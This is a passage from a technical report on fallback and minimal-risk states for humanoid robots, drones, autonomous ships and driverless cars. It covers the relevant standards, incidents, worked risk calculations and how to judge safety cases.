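Most of the failed stops in simulation were collisions. The stopping routine moved the arms to a standard pose regardless of the surroundings, so the upper body hit things while the feet stood still. This suggests that having the robot keep its arms where they are, or retract them along the path they came by, when it stops beside a conveyor would be an easier remedy than building a better network. The network did worse when the simulated floor had more grip than usual, recognising only 74.7% of the unsafe states, because the robot tripped over its own feet as it braked.

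Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold makes the monitor good enough for SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels. With that threshold, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but accepted only 62% of safe ones. The SIL 2 argument is weak because the level requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours for a function in frequent use, and accuracy on a sample of simulated states does not establish such a rate. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that the monitor gives probabilistic confidence but no certifiable guarantee.

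### Falling with less damage

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one neural network to detect unavoidable falls and another to control the robot as it falls. The detector gave 0.41 seconds' warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. A setting that gave 0.70 seconds' warning raised this error rate to 0.16%.

The detector runs 50 times a second, so an error rate of 0.06% would make the robot drop to the floor about every 33 seconds if errors were independent and as common in ordinary walking as in the tests. The real rate should be far lower, because the test data came from robots that the researchers had deliberately disturbed. The detector also raised no false alarms when they gently pushed the real robot. They would still need to report false alarms per hour of normal work.

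| Measure | Comparison | Reduction with SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force, simulation | Robot keeps trying to walk | 68.3% |
| Peak contact force, simulation | Joints go limp but resist movement | 59% |
| Peak impulse, real G1 | Joints go limp but resist movement | 22.1% |

Only the last row was measured on hardware. Impulse is force added up over time, so it can fall by less than the peak force does. A similar measure fell by 18% in simulation, so the hardware test supports the simulated impulse figures, but it doesn't confirm the 68.3% figure.

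SafeFall protects the robot, especially its head and hands, but its training does not discourage the robot from landing on a bystander. A person walking away at 1.6 m/s covers only 0.66 metres in 0.41 seconds. A version for shared spaces would need to know where people are and fall away from them. It would also need to handle stairs, since SafeFall works reliably only on nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) addresses the terrain problem with a single program that uses vision to control both falling and standing up again.

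Copying how people fall is of limited use for humanoids. People protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm, but *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a robot with even one broken wrist has to stop work for repair.

Padding works without warning or working software. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a soft material that stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 metre, a 12 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. Bare elbow joints failed after about 20 drops, while padded ones survived more than 40. Padding should also help a person under the robot, but 11.2 kilonewtons is far above the few hundred newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for brief contact with most parts of the body. The test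 used a hard surface, which produces higher forces than a body would, so researchers still need to measure the impact of a padded humanoid on a human-like dummy.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

BSI says existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots in factories. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

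ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on the text. A planned second part will cover installing the robots.

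Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting of the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had announced no date. The new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for perhaps a year and a half, makers of factory humanoids will have to show that their machines are safe without a dedicated standard. The same robot may also come under different standards in a factory and in a shop, so a buyer first has to decide where it will work.

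Novanta says the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. As with the UN's driving rules, this makes testing harder. A useful minimum test would require the robot to reach a stable position from any point in its stride with one sensor or motor disabled.

### Robots run by large learned models

Some newer robots decide what to do using a large model trained on text and images, and their builders can give the model written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution and places it at the start of the model's instructions. To test the rules, the paper introduces ASIMOV, a collection of situations for checking whether a model makes the desired judgements about safe behaviour.

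The judgements matched in 68.7% of cases with one machine-written constitution, and in 80.6% after a program had amended its rules. Better wording therefore helps, but nearly one judgement in five was still wrong. This does not mean that a robot would act unsafely one time in five, because the test cases are not a sample of ordinary work. The test also doesn't measure whether a robot carries out a correct judgement safely. The paper cites a 2024 demonstration that attackers could use crafted instructions to bypass the safeguards of commercial robots.

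For these reasons, written rules should not be the only protection. A separate safety controller, like the one on the nuclear inspection robot, can override the model without having to interpret its reasoning. Agility says Digit's onboard safety computer similarly intervenes if the main system makes a bad decision. A control barrier function can provide some of the same protection without stopping the robot.

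The two layers catch different errors:

| Unsafe action | Safety controller | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging an arm too fast near a person | Can limit speed and distance | Little use, because the model may react too slowly |
| Parking in front of a fire exit | Can prevent it if the exit is on the robot's map | Can cover exits that are missing from the map |
| Leaving a pan of boiling water at the edge of a table | Detects nothing wrong | The only protection |
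| Mixing two cleaning products that give off toxic gas | Detects nothing wrong | The only protection |

The last two rows are the most worrying because only the written rules apply. Until models judge such cases more reliably, builders can restrict the robot's tasks, just as they can give a car a narrow operational design domain. For instance, they can keep hot liquids and chemicals out of the robot's reach.

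The controller on an arm can cut the power whatever the model is doing. On a humanoid, it has to rely on the balancing software to make the robot stand or kneel, and that software is often a learned program too. Like a car's main and backup systems, the model and the balancing software should not share a computer or a power supply. Agility is moving some safety functions, including the detection of people, onto computing hardware designed for safety. The balancing software needs to run on such hardware too.

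## Fallback states for drones and ships

Stopping in place is not a reliable fallback state for a drone or a ship. A hovering drone, like a standing humanoid, falls if its motors lose power, but it falls much further. A ship floats without power, but wind and currents keep moving it after the engine stops, sometimes towards rocks.

### What a drone can do after a fault

Designers usually give a drone several fallbacks and an order in which to try them. Later fallbacks need less working equipment but leave fewer choices.

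| Fallback | What it needs | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold position | A position fix and battery charge | Lost satellite navigation, strong wind, a low battery |
| 2. Return home | A position fix, the correct home point, a clear route and enough charge | The same faults, or too great a distance |
| 3. Divert to a prepared site | The same, plus a stored list of sites | No free site within range |
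| 4. Land at once | Control of the descent and clear ground below | People, wires or water underneath; a failed motor on most four-rotor drones |
| 5. End the flight with a parachute or motor cut | A working trigger and ground where a fall is tolerable | People underneath; too little height for the parachute to open |

A drone can do all of these without the radio link if it stores the home point, the sites and the rules on board. When the link drops, a drone typically holds position for a short time in case the link returns, then flies home. While the link is down, the pilot can't check whether a site on the drone's list is occupied, such as a sports field full of children.

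A drone that loses its position fix can't use any of the first three options unless it can also navigate by camera. It can still level itself and descend, but it drifts with the wind.

Cutting the motors and releasing a parachute suit different places. If a 5 kg drone cuts its motors at 100 metres, it lands within about 5 seconds, close to where it was, and hits the ground at up to 44 m/s. A parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s reduces the impact energy to roughly an eightieth, but the descent takes 20 seconds, during which a 10 m/s wind carries the drone 200 metres. The parachute is better over a town, while the motor cut may be better over an empty field with a motorway downwind.

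### The point of no return

Suppose a delivery drone flies at 15 m/s through the air and its battery lasts 25 minutes at a constant rate of use. Setting aside 5 minutes for landing leaves T = 1,200 seconds. Let v be the airspeed and w the headwind on the way home, which pushes the drone along on the way out. The farthest distance d from which it can still return satisfies

d/(v + w) + d/(v − w) = T, so d = T(v² − w²)/(2v)

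| Headwind on the way home | Farthest distance | Time out | Time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 km | 10 min | 10 min |
| 5 m/s | 8 km | 6 min 40 s | 13 min 20 s |
| 10 m/s | 5 km | 3 min 20 s | 16 min 40 s |

If the headwind is on the way out, the distances are the same and the two times are swapped. Either way, the slow leg adds more time than the fast leg saves.

Wind that picks up during the flight is more dangerous. After flying 7 km in still air, the drone has 1,033 seconds of battery left, including the reserve, and needs 467 seconds to get home. If a 10 m/s headwind then sets in, its ground speed on the way back falls to 5 m/s and it comes down about 1.8 km short of home. Flying with the wind, it could cover 18 km without touching the reserve, so it could still reach a prepared landing site 10 km downwind.

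A simple rule such as "return at 30% charge" doesn't account for this. With 30% left, this drone can fly 6.75 km in still air but only 2.25 km against that headwind. A better requirement would be: "If the flying time left, minus the reserve, falls to the time needed to fly home in the measured wind, and no other prepared site is in range, then the drone shall turn back immediately."

### A landing on a power line

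In September 2022, a Wing delivery drone made a precautionary landing at Browns Plains, near Brisbane. It landed on an 11,000-volt power line, caught fire and fell to the ground. Roughly 2,000 customers lost power for about 45 minutes.

The drone was under control as it descended, so the danger came from where it landed. Thin wires are hard for a camera to see, but power lines don't move, so a stored map can mark them as forbidden. With such a map, the fallback can change from "land at once" to "land at the nearest point clear of mapped obstacles", which may add only a few seconds of flight. The drone would still need its sensors to find people and vehicles.

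### Rules for lost links and stray drones

EU product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If the drone can't recover the link, it must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Manufacturers can decide how long the drone waits and which fallback comes first. Predictability matters because air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away from a drone only if they know where it will go.

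For riskier flights, European operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. It divides the space around the flight into zones, each with its own response:

| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Flight geography, where the drone is meant to fly | Normal flight |
| Contingency volume around it | Bring the drone back or land it |
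| Ground risk buffer beyond that | End the flight at once |
| Adjacent area | The drone should never get here |

The first two zones together form the operational volume. SORA's basic *containment* requirement is that no probable failure should take a drone out of this volume. Where the adjacent area is more sensitive, for instance because crowds gather there, SORA also requires that no single failure should take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer.

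A common starting rule is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground. At 100 metres, the drone in the earlier example would land inside this buffer if it fell without its parachute, but could drift 100 metres past the buffer with the parachute open. The operator would have to double the buffer, fly at 50 metres while keeping the 100-metre buffer, or not fly in such wind.

An accident in England shows why the device that ends the flight has to work independently. In July 2019, a 95 kg demonstrator drone built by the racing company Alauda went out of control at Goodwood. The operators' kill switch had no effect, and the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into controlled airspace. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses.

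The United States has no general rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Most commercial flights need an individual waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Operators therefore settle their lost-link procedures case by case. The FAA's proposed replacement, Part 108, would limit flights to 400 feet and require them to start from access-controlled sites with approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

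The FAA sent the final text to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making it public, Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Ryan (2026) writes in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on when the legal deadline passed on 7 December. DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA had already missed a presidential deadline in February, and calls right of way the most contested part of the proposal.

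Under that part, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. AOPA, a pilots' association, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether they broadcast or not. The dispute matters for fallbacks because a drone flying home without a link has no pilot to watch for aircraft that are not broadcasting, and a drone descending under a parachute cannot give way.

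### The fallback state in the code for autonomous ships

A large ship can take several kilometres to stop. Manoeuvring standards from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, generally allow up to 15 ship lengths for a full-astern stop, or 3 km for a ship 200 metres long. Once stopped, the ship starts to drift.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032. Until then, each government decides whether to apply the code.

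IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* uses "operational design domain" for a single system, such as navigation, and "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. The difference determines the response:

| Condition | Meaning in the code |
|---|---|
| Degraded state | A system has left its own domain, but the ship is still within its envelope |
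| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state, or is exceeding its capabilities |

If a ship loses one of two radars, it may be able to continue at lower speed in a degraded state. The code does not consistently distinguish degraded states from fallback states, because its chapter on system design describes operating at reduced performance as a fallback state. A designer who followed that wording could treat an ordinary degraded state as the ship's fallback.

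The code goes further than most road rules in two respects. Its "fallback response" covers entering the state, staying in it safely and recovering from it, whereas Kröger and Brettin found that rules for cars mostly do not cover what happens after the car has stopped. The code also limits the risk: "Being in a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk." The definition of a minimal risk condition includes no such limit. However, the code gives no figure for intolerable risk, so the designer and the approving authority have to agree on one.

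Each ship's official record must list the entry conditions and the planned response for every fallback state. If there are several states, the record must also give any order of use and differences between phases of the voyage. The form pairs each circumstance with a response, as in the earlier tables for cars, but has no separate column for a deadline.

### Drifting, anchoring, holding position or steaming slowly

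The code leaves the choice of state to the designer. The comparison below is an inference from what each state requires.

| State | Depth | Traffic | Weather | Nearness to shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Any | Poor in busy lanes, because the ship cannot move aside | The ship may lie side-on to the waves and roll heavily | Needs hours of open water downwind |
| Anchoring | Shallow water only | Poor in shipping lanes | The anchor may drag in a storm | Often the best choice |
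| Holding position with thrusters | Any | The ship can still move aside | Works until wind or current exceeds the thrust | Good while power lasts |
| Steaming slowly | Any navigable depth | Needs steering and a working lookout | Often best in heavy seas, heading into the waves | Needs room to turn |

Suppose a ship loses its engine 18.5 km (10 nautical miles) from a coast and drifts towards it at 1 m/s. It will run aground in a little over five hours, and the nearest tug needs six. Drifting alone therefore fails. If the ship has 300 metres of anchor chain and needs a length five times the depth, it can anchor in up to 60 metres of water. Where the seabed rises to that depth 3 km from the shore, the ship gets there after about 4.3 hours, drops its anchor and waits for the tug. (All these figures except the unit conversion are invented.)

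The ship thus needs two fallback states in sequence, because during the first it moves to a place where that state is no longer acceptable. A car on the hard shoulder may also wait for hours, but it stays where it stopped.

If the anchor drags, the ship may have only 50 minutes before it hits the shore. The code provides for contingency plans when a ship goes beyond its fallback states, and for an alarm when it cannot enter one. It also requires emergency towing arrangements and an anchor that can be released remotely or automatically. These plans may depend on people ashore and a working link, so the ship also needs a last state that it can enter without either. Near the coast, it could drop anchor. A small battery-powered controller would release the brake so that the anchor falls under its own weight, and the same battery would power warning lights and a position broadcast. Far from land,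 the ship could drift with the lights and the broadcast on.

Depending on the risk assessment, the code may call for more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time. Holding position and steaming slowly both need propulsion, so a single engine-room fire can make both impossible. Anchoring and slow steaming are a better pair if the anchor release has its own power supply.

In a narrow channel, even that pair may not be enough. In March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power minutes before it reached the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The crew dropped an anchor, but the ship hit the bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. The Dali had a full crew, but an autonomous ship would face the same physical limits. In such a channel, the fallback has to be in place beforehand, such as tugs already attached to the ship.

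### The shipping industry's earlier ideas

*Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), a proposal by South Korea and the shipowners' association ICS, suggested three steps: a degraded state, a fallback state and an "accident state" for when fallback responses have failed. The adopted code kept the first two terms but relies on contingency plans instead of the third. Including the accident state would have made the final step more explicit, but the term alone would not have given a ship any further action to take.

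In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) considered three unmanned ships controlled from one centre on shore by one bridge operator and one engine operator. They recommended that a critical event on one ship should send the other two into a minimum risk condition as well, and that the centre should have an emergency-stop button for the whole fleet.

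This would free the operators to deal with the emergency. But one ship might be in open water while another was approaching a harbour, so the button must let each ship choose the fallback state that suits its position, rather than send all three the same command. A false alarm at the control centre would also disrupt the whole fleet.

Classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and inspect them, certify autonomous equipment function by function. Under the American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2022), a ship might carry the label AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), which means that it navigates autonomously while operators on board and ashore supervise it periodically. Each function also gets a category based on the consequences of its failure.

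The label does not mean that the ship can sail without a crew, and the society considers fully unmanned ships case by case. With people on board, a call to the bridge may be a sufficient fallback if the navigation system fails. A port would therefore learn more about what an unmanned ship will do after a failure from the fallback table in the IMO record than from the label.

### Recomputing the fallback on the way

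The acceptable fallback for a drone or ship changes during the journey, so the vehicle has to keep recalculating which fallbacks it can still complete at a tolerable risk. Driverless cars that keep a stopping trajectory ready do much the same, but a drone or ship may have to switch to a different kind of fallback several times on an ordinary trip.

The calculation has to run often enough to keep up with the vehicle and look far enough ahead to leave time to act. A drone flying at 15 m/s crosses a 60-metre-wide motorway in 4 seconds, so it should check before crossing that it could still reach the far side or turn back if a fault occurred. A ship can recompute every few minutes in open water, but if it needs 3 km to stop, it has to look well over 3 km ahead. For a ship approaching a bridge, a suitable requirement would be "If the tugs are not attached 5 km before the bridge, then the ship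 shall begin to stop immediately."

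## Judging whether a fallback is safe enough

Most road rules, like the code for autonomous ships, set no numerical limit on tolerable risk. Anyone deciding whether to accept a driverless car therefore needs a risk limit and a reason to believe the car stays below it. The maker usually explains that reason in a safety case.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For example, "The parking brake holds the car without power" is a claim, and a report of a successful test is evidence. A good case also includes *defeaters*, which are doubts that could overturn a claim. Here, one defeater is that the test may have used a level surface, although the car will sometimes stop on a hill.

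The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues provides a pattern for such arguments. The top claim is that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Below it, one claim covers operation in the conditions the designers planned for, and another covers excursions outside them. For excursions, the maker must show that the machine recognises when it is leaving those conditions, follows a strategy with acceptable risk, and crosses the boundary safely. For planned conditions, the maker must also identify the hazardous failures that the design could cause and show that the countermeasures are sufficient.

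Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". They cover only a single machine, and only the work done before it enters service, so a maker could follow their pattern closely without ever considering a software fault that stops a thousand cars at once.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Makers can choose their own safety arguments. UL Standards & Engagement gives the example of a case for avoiding pedestrians, in which the car drives around the pedestrians it detects, or stops if it can't get around them. Such a case is incomplete unless it also covers what can happen to the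 stopped car.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. This matters for fallbacks because fifty faults that each add a risk of 10⁻⁹ per km look negligible one at a time but together add 5×10⁻⁸ per km. The standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a reviewer can't accept a design just because its maker followed the standard.

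### A short case for the motorway car

Suppose the maker's top claim is "The car reaches and holds an acceptable state after any single failure". A much shortened case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of single failures is complete enough | Analysts considered how each part could go wrong | Failure analysis, fault logs from test cars | One damaged cable disables two parts that the analysts treated as separate |
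| 2. The car detects each failure in time | Each failure has a monitor and a deadline | Measured detection times | A sensor sends plausible but wrong data |
| 3. The car can still reach a stopping place | The remaining equipment is enough for at least one type of stop | Simulations, and track tests with each part disabled | All the track tests took place on a dry road |
| 4. The car holds that state | The brake needs no power, and the hazard lights have their own battery | Tests with the main supply cut | The battery runs out before help arrives |
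| 5. The total risk is below the limit | Fallbacks are rare enough, and help comes soon enough | Fleet logs, recovery times | Many cars stop at once |

"Single failure" has to mean a single cause, however many parts it affects. If water in one compartment disables both the main computer and its backup, the car must still reach an acceptable state, or the top claim is false.

Sound evidence can still fail to support a claim. Suppose the maker unplugs the radar 200 times and the car detects the loss within 0.3 seconds each time. The loss is easy to detect because an unplugged radar sends nothing, so the tests provide little evidence that the car would detect a fault in the slush-covered radar described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that analysts look specifically for "erroneous but credible" errors and intermittent ones.

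All five claims have to hold. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 77% confident that all five are true.

### How often, how risky and for how long

Claim 5 needs a calculation. The three quantities in the test by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, as Kröger and Brettin summarise it, are the frequency, risk and duration of stops. One way to combine them is:

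harm per km = fallbacks per km × (risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute stopped × minutes until resolved)

With the invented figures used earlier for the hard shoulder, a 30-minute stop has a 6.5×10⁻⁴ chance of a serious collision, including the manoeuvre. If the car performs one fallback per 10,000 km, the result is

10⁻⁴ × 6.5×10⁻⁴ = 6.5×10⁻⁸ per km

or one serious collision in about 15 million km. Suppose the reviewer has set a limit of 1×10⁻⁸ per km, also invented. The design exceeds it by a factor of 6.5, and the maker can try several changes:

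| Design | Serious collisions per km |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5×10⁻⁸ |
| Help arrives in 15 minutes | 3.5×10⁻⁸ |
| Half as many fallbacks | 3.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Both changes | 1.8×10⁻⁸ |
| Original, but 2% of stops end in a traffic lane | 12.4×10⁻⁸ |

Even both improvements together are not enough. If help arrived in 15 minutes, the car would still have to reduce its fallbacks to one per 35,000 km. The last row uses the earlier figure of about 3% for half an hour in a live lane. The few stops in a live lane would cause almost half the total harm, so a reviewer should look at them first.

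A maker can also improve the result without making the car safer, by having it ignore weak signs of trouble. A car that never stops has no fallback risk under this formula, however dangerously it drives on. The reviewer also needs to know how often the car should have begun a fallback but didn't, and what harm followed.

The limit is a judgement about other people's safety. Hawkins and colleagues note that a car's engineers often decide whether a risk is acceptable, although the car's occupants and other road users bear that risk. They want manufacturers to document and communicate the basis for the decision.

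### When many cars stop at once

The formula assumes that one car's stop does not lengthen another's. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day. At one fallback per 10,000 km, the fleet has 200 stops a day. At 6.5×10⁻⁴ serious collisions per stop, those stops would lead to an average of about 47 serious collisions a year.

A faulty software update could also stop 1,000 of the cars on hard shoulders at once, with no way to restart them remotely. If 50 recovery trucks each collect one car an hour, the last car waits 20 hours and the average wait is 10.5 hours. The risk per stop rises to about 1.3%, so the expected number of serious collisions is 13. It would have been 0.65 if each car had waited only half an hour.

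The event adds 1.4% to the year's stops but 27% to the expected collisions. The 27% is an optimistic estimate, because 1,000 cars might fill the available shoulders and block lanes. A safety case for a fleet therefore needs a separate claim about simultaneous stops. The maker could support that claim by releasing updates to a few cars at a time, or by showing that cars can drive slowly to an exit without the faulty function.

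### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately disable or corrupt a part | Whether the car detects that fault and responds in time | How often the fault occurs, or what happens with faults nobody thought of |
| Simulation | How the fallback works in many combinations of fault, traffic and weather, including dangerous ones | Whether real sensors, tyres and drivers behave like the models |
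| Track tests | How the real car steers, brakes and holds its position | How it copes with the full variety of traffic and weather |
| Road data | How often fallbacks occur, where they end and how long they last | Rare failures, until the fleet has driven a very long way |
| Incident reports | Kinds of failure that the designers missed | Rates, unless somebody also records distance and successful stops |

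Makers can combine these methods. For instance, they can connect the car's real computer to simulated sensors, run thousands of stops, and then repeat a sample of them on a track. If the track results differ from the simulated ones, the reviewer has reason to distrust the rest of the simulated results.

Unlike testing, mathematical proof can cover every case in a model of the car. Hawkins and colleagues still recommend combining proof with tests, because the model may leave out something important about the real car or its surroundings.

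### How many successful tests are enough

Suppose a maker claims that fewer than one fallback in 1,000 fails. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The maker needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700, and the maker can't skip the extra trials by explaining the failure away.

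The figure of 3,000 is valid only if the trials are independent, the testers recognise every failure, the car's design stays the same, and the mix of faults and conditions matches real use. The mix is the hardest to get right. A car that always stops correctly in the dry but fails once in 100 stops in the rain would pass any number of dry tests. To support the same claim separately for each of ten kinds of fault, the maker needs about 30,000 trials.

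If a car falls back once per 10,000 km, collecting 3,000 trials on the road takes 30 million km of driving. At 200 km per car per day, 20 test cars would need about 20 years to cover that distance, while the fleet of 10,000 cars would need 15 days. Most of the evidence before launch must therefore come from simulation and deliberately triggered faults. The reviewer can also make approval for a larger fleet depend on road data from a small one.

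One failure in 1,000 fallbacks may also be too many. At one fallback per 10,000 km, a fallback would fail every 10 million km. If one in ten of those failures caused a serious collision (an invented figure), these collisions alone would reach the limit of 1×10⁻⁸ per km.

### Is a lower average risk enough?

Many companies and officials judge automated cars by comparing their total harm with that of human drivers. The simplest argument for this is that if automated cars would kill 90 people where human drivers would kill 100, rejecting them would mean ten more deaths. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), a paper by Koopman and Widen in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, describes two versions of the idea. A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that licensing is justifiable only if the technology is expected to cause less harm than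 human driving. A report by Kalra and Groves that year popularised the view that automated cars should be deployed even if they are only 10% safer than human drivers.

Comparing totals also shows how much fallbacks contribute to the overall risk. Koopman and Widen cite a UK rate of one death per 192 million miles, or about 309 million km. If one serious collision in 20 is fatal (an invented figure), the original design in the table causes one death per 308 million km through its fallbacks alone. That is about equal to the UK rate, even before adding deaths from ordinary driving.

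Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars must reduce total harm, but argue that this is not enough, partly because comparisons of harm are easy to get wrong. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest, so a fleet that drives mainly on safe roads will compare well with a statewide average.

Differences between vehicles can also distort the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that people driving older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, people driving a new model with automatic emergency braking have 80, and the same model under computer control has 90 over the same distance. The automated car has 10% fewer crashes than the older cars, but 12.5% more than the same model driven by people. Comparing it only with older cars hides the added risk from automation behind the benefit of emergency braking. Koopman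 and Widen call this effect a risk subsidy.

They also object to ignoring who gets hurt. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. A fallback can shift risk this way by stopping where passengers are safer but recovery workers or motorcyclists face more danger. Courts also do not excuse a negligent act on the grounds that the driver was careful on other days.

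Finally, total deaths are hard to measure early on. The cited US rate is one death per 74 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the trials, a fleet would need to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A large fleet can cover that distance, but probably not with a single version of its software.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on total risk. Others could protect particular groups or require cars to clear the way for fire engines. The weakness is that constraints can conflict, such as clearing the way for an ambulance and staying still near people, and the proposed definition doesn't determine which should take priority.

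For a fallback, the dispute matters most when a repair would delay the launch, because a good average is no reason to accept a fault that is quick and cheap to repair. Suppose a fleet would save ten lives a year overall despite a poor fallback that would take six months to repair. If the repair would take no longer after launch, delaying the launch for it would mean five more deaths. This is a serious argument for launching, but it depends on the figure of ten, which nobody can measure reliably until the fleet has driven a long way. A reviewer can often avoid the choice by first approving the car only for roads where its existing fallback works well.

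### What crash counts miss

By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases caused an injury, so an injury count would omit them all. Eleven occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so a reviewer would need the number of emergency calls and robotaxi trips there to judge whether the cars behaved worse than elsewhere.

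UL 4600 requires makers to keep tracking *safety performance indicators* after release. For fallbacks, useful ones would be:

- minutes spent stationary in a live lane per million km
- the share of lane stops made beside a usable shoulder
- the number of emergency vehicles delayed, and for how long
- how often drivers behind had to brake hard or swerve
- the largest number of cars stopped at once in the same area

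These indicators can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In the fleet of 10,000 cars, if 2% of stops end in the lane for half an hour each, the cars block live lanes for a total of two hours a day. If a software update doubled that time, the increase would be visible in the logs within days. On the earlier figures, serious collisions with the stopped cars would rise from about one every eight days to one every four, but it could take a month or more to distinguish that rise from chance.

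Makers should also count crashes for which another driver is at fault. When somebody runs into a car that has stopped without an obvious reason, the driver behind may be legally at fault, but the stop still contributed. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to have fewer total crashes, and fewer at-fault crashes, than human drivers. *When Stopping Fails* describes a proposed IEEE standard, P3474, for assessing whether people can understand and predict what an automated vehicle does. Such assessments could show how drivers respond to a fallback before the car performs one in traffic.

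### Warning signs for a reviewer

- The case treats "minimal risk" as if it meant "acceptable risk", or gives no limit at all.
- It ends when the car stops. There is no claim about lights, passengers, recovery or restarting.
- The tests cover only faults that are easy to detect, such as unplugged sensors and dead computers.
- Healthy cars performed the fallback tests, or the tests used an older version of the software.
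- The maker gives an average recovery time but no figure for the slowest 5% of recoveries, and has no plan for a hundred stops at once.
- Two supposedly independent systems share a power cable, a sensor or a piece of software.
- The risk score counts only the people inside the car.
- Fallbacks became much rarer after an update, and nobody checked whether the car had stopped reacting to real faults.
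- The maker compares its cars with human drivers on different roads, in older vehicles or in worse weather.
- The case lists no unresolved doubts. For a machine that drives on public roads, this more likely means that nobody looked for them than that none exist. The reviewer can ask the maker which test result would have led it to withdraw the design.
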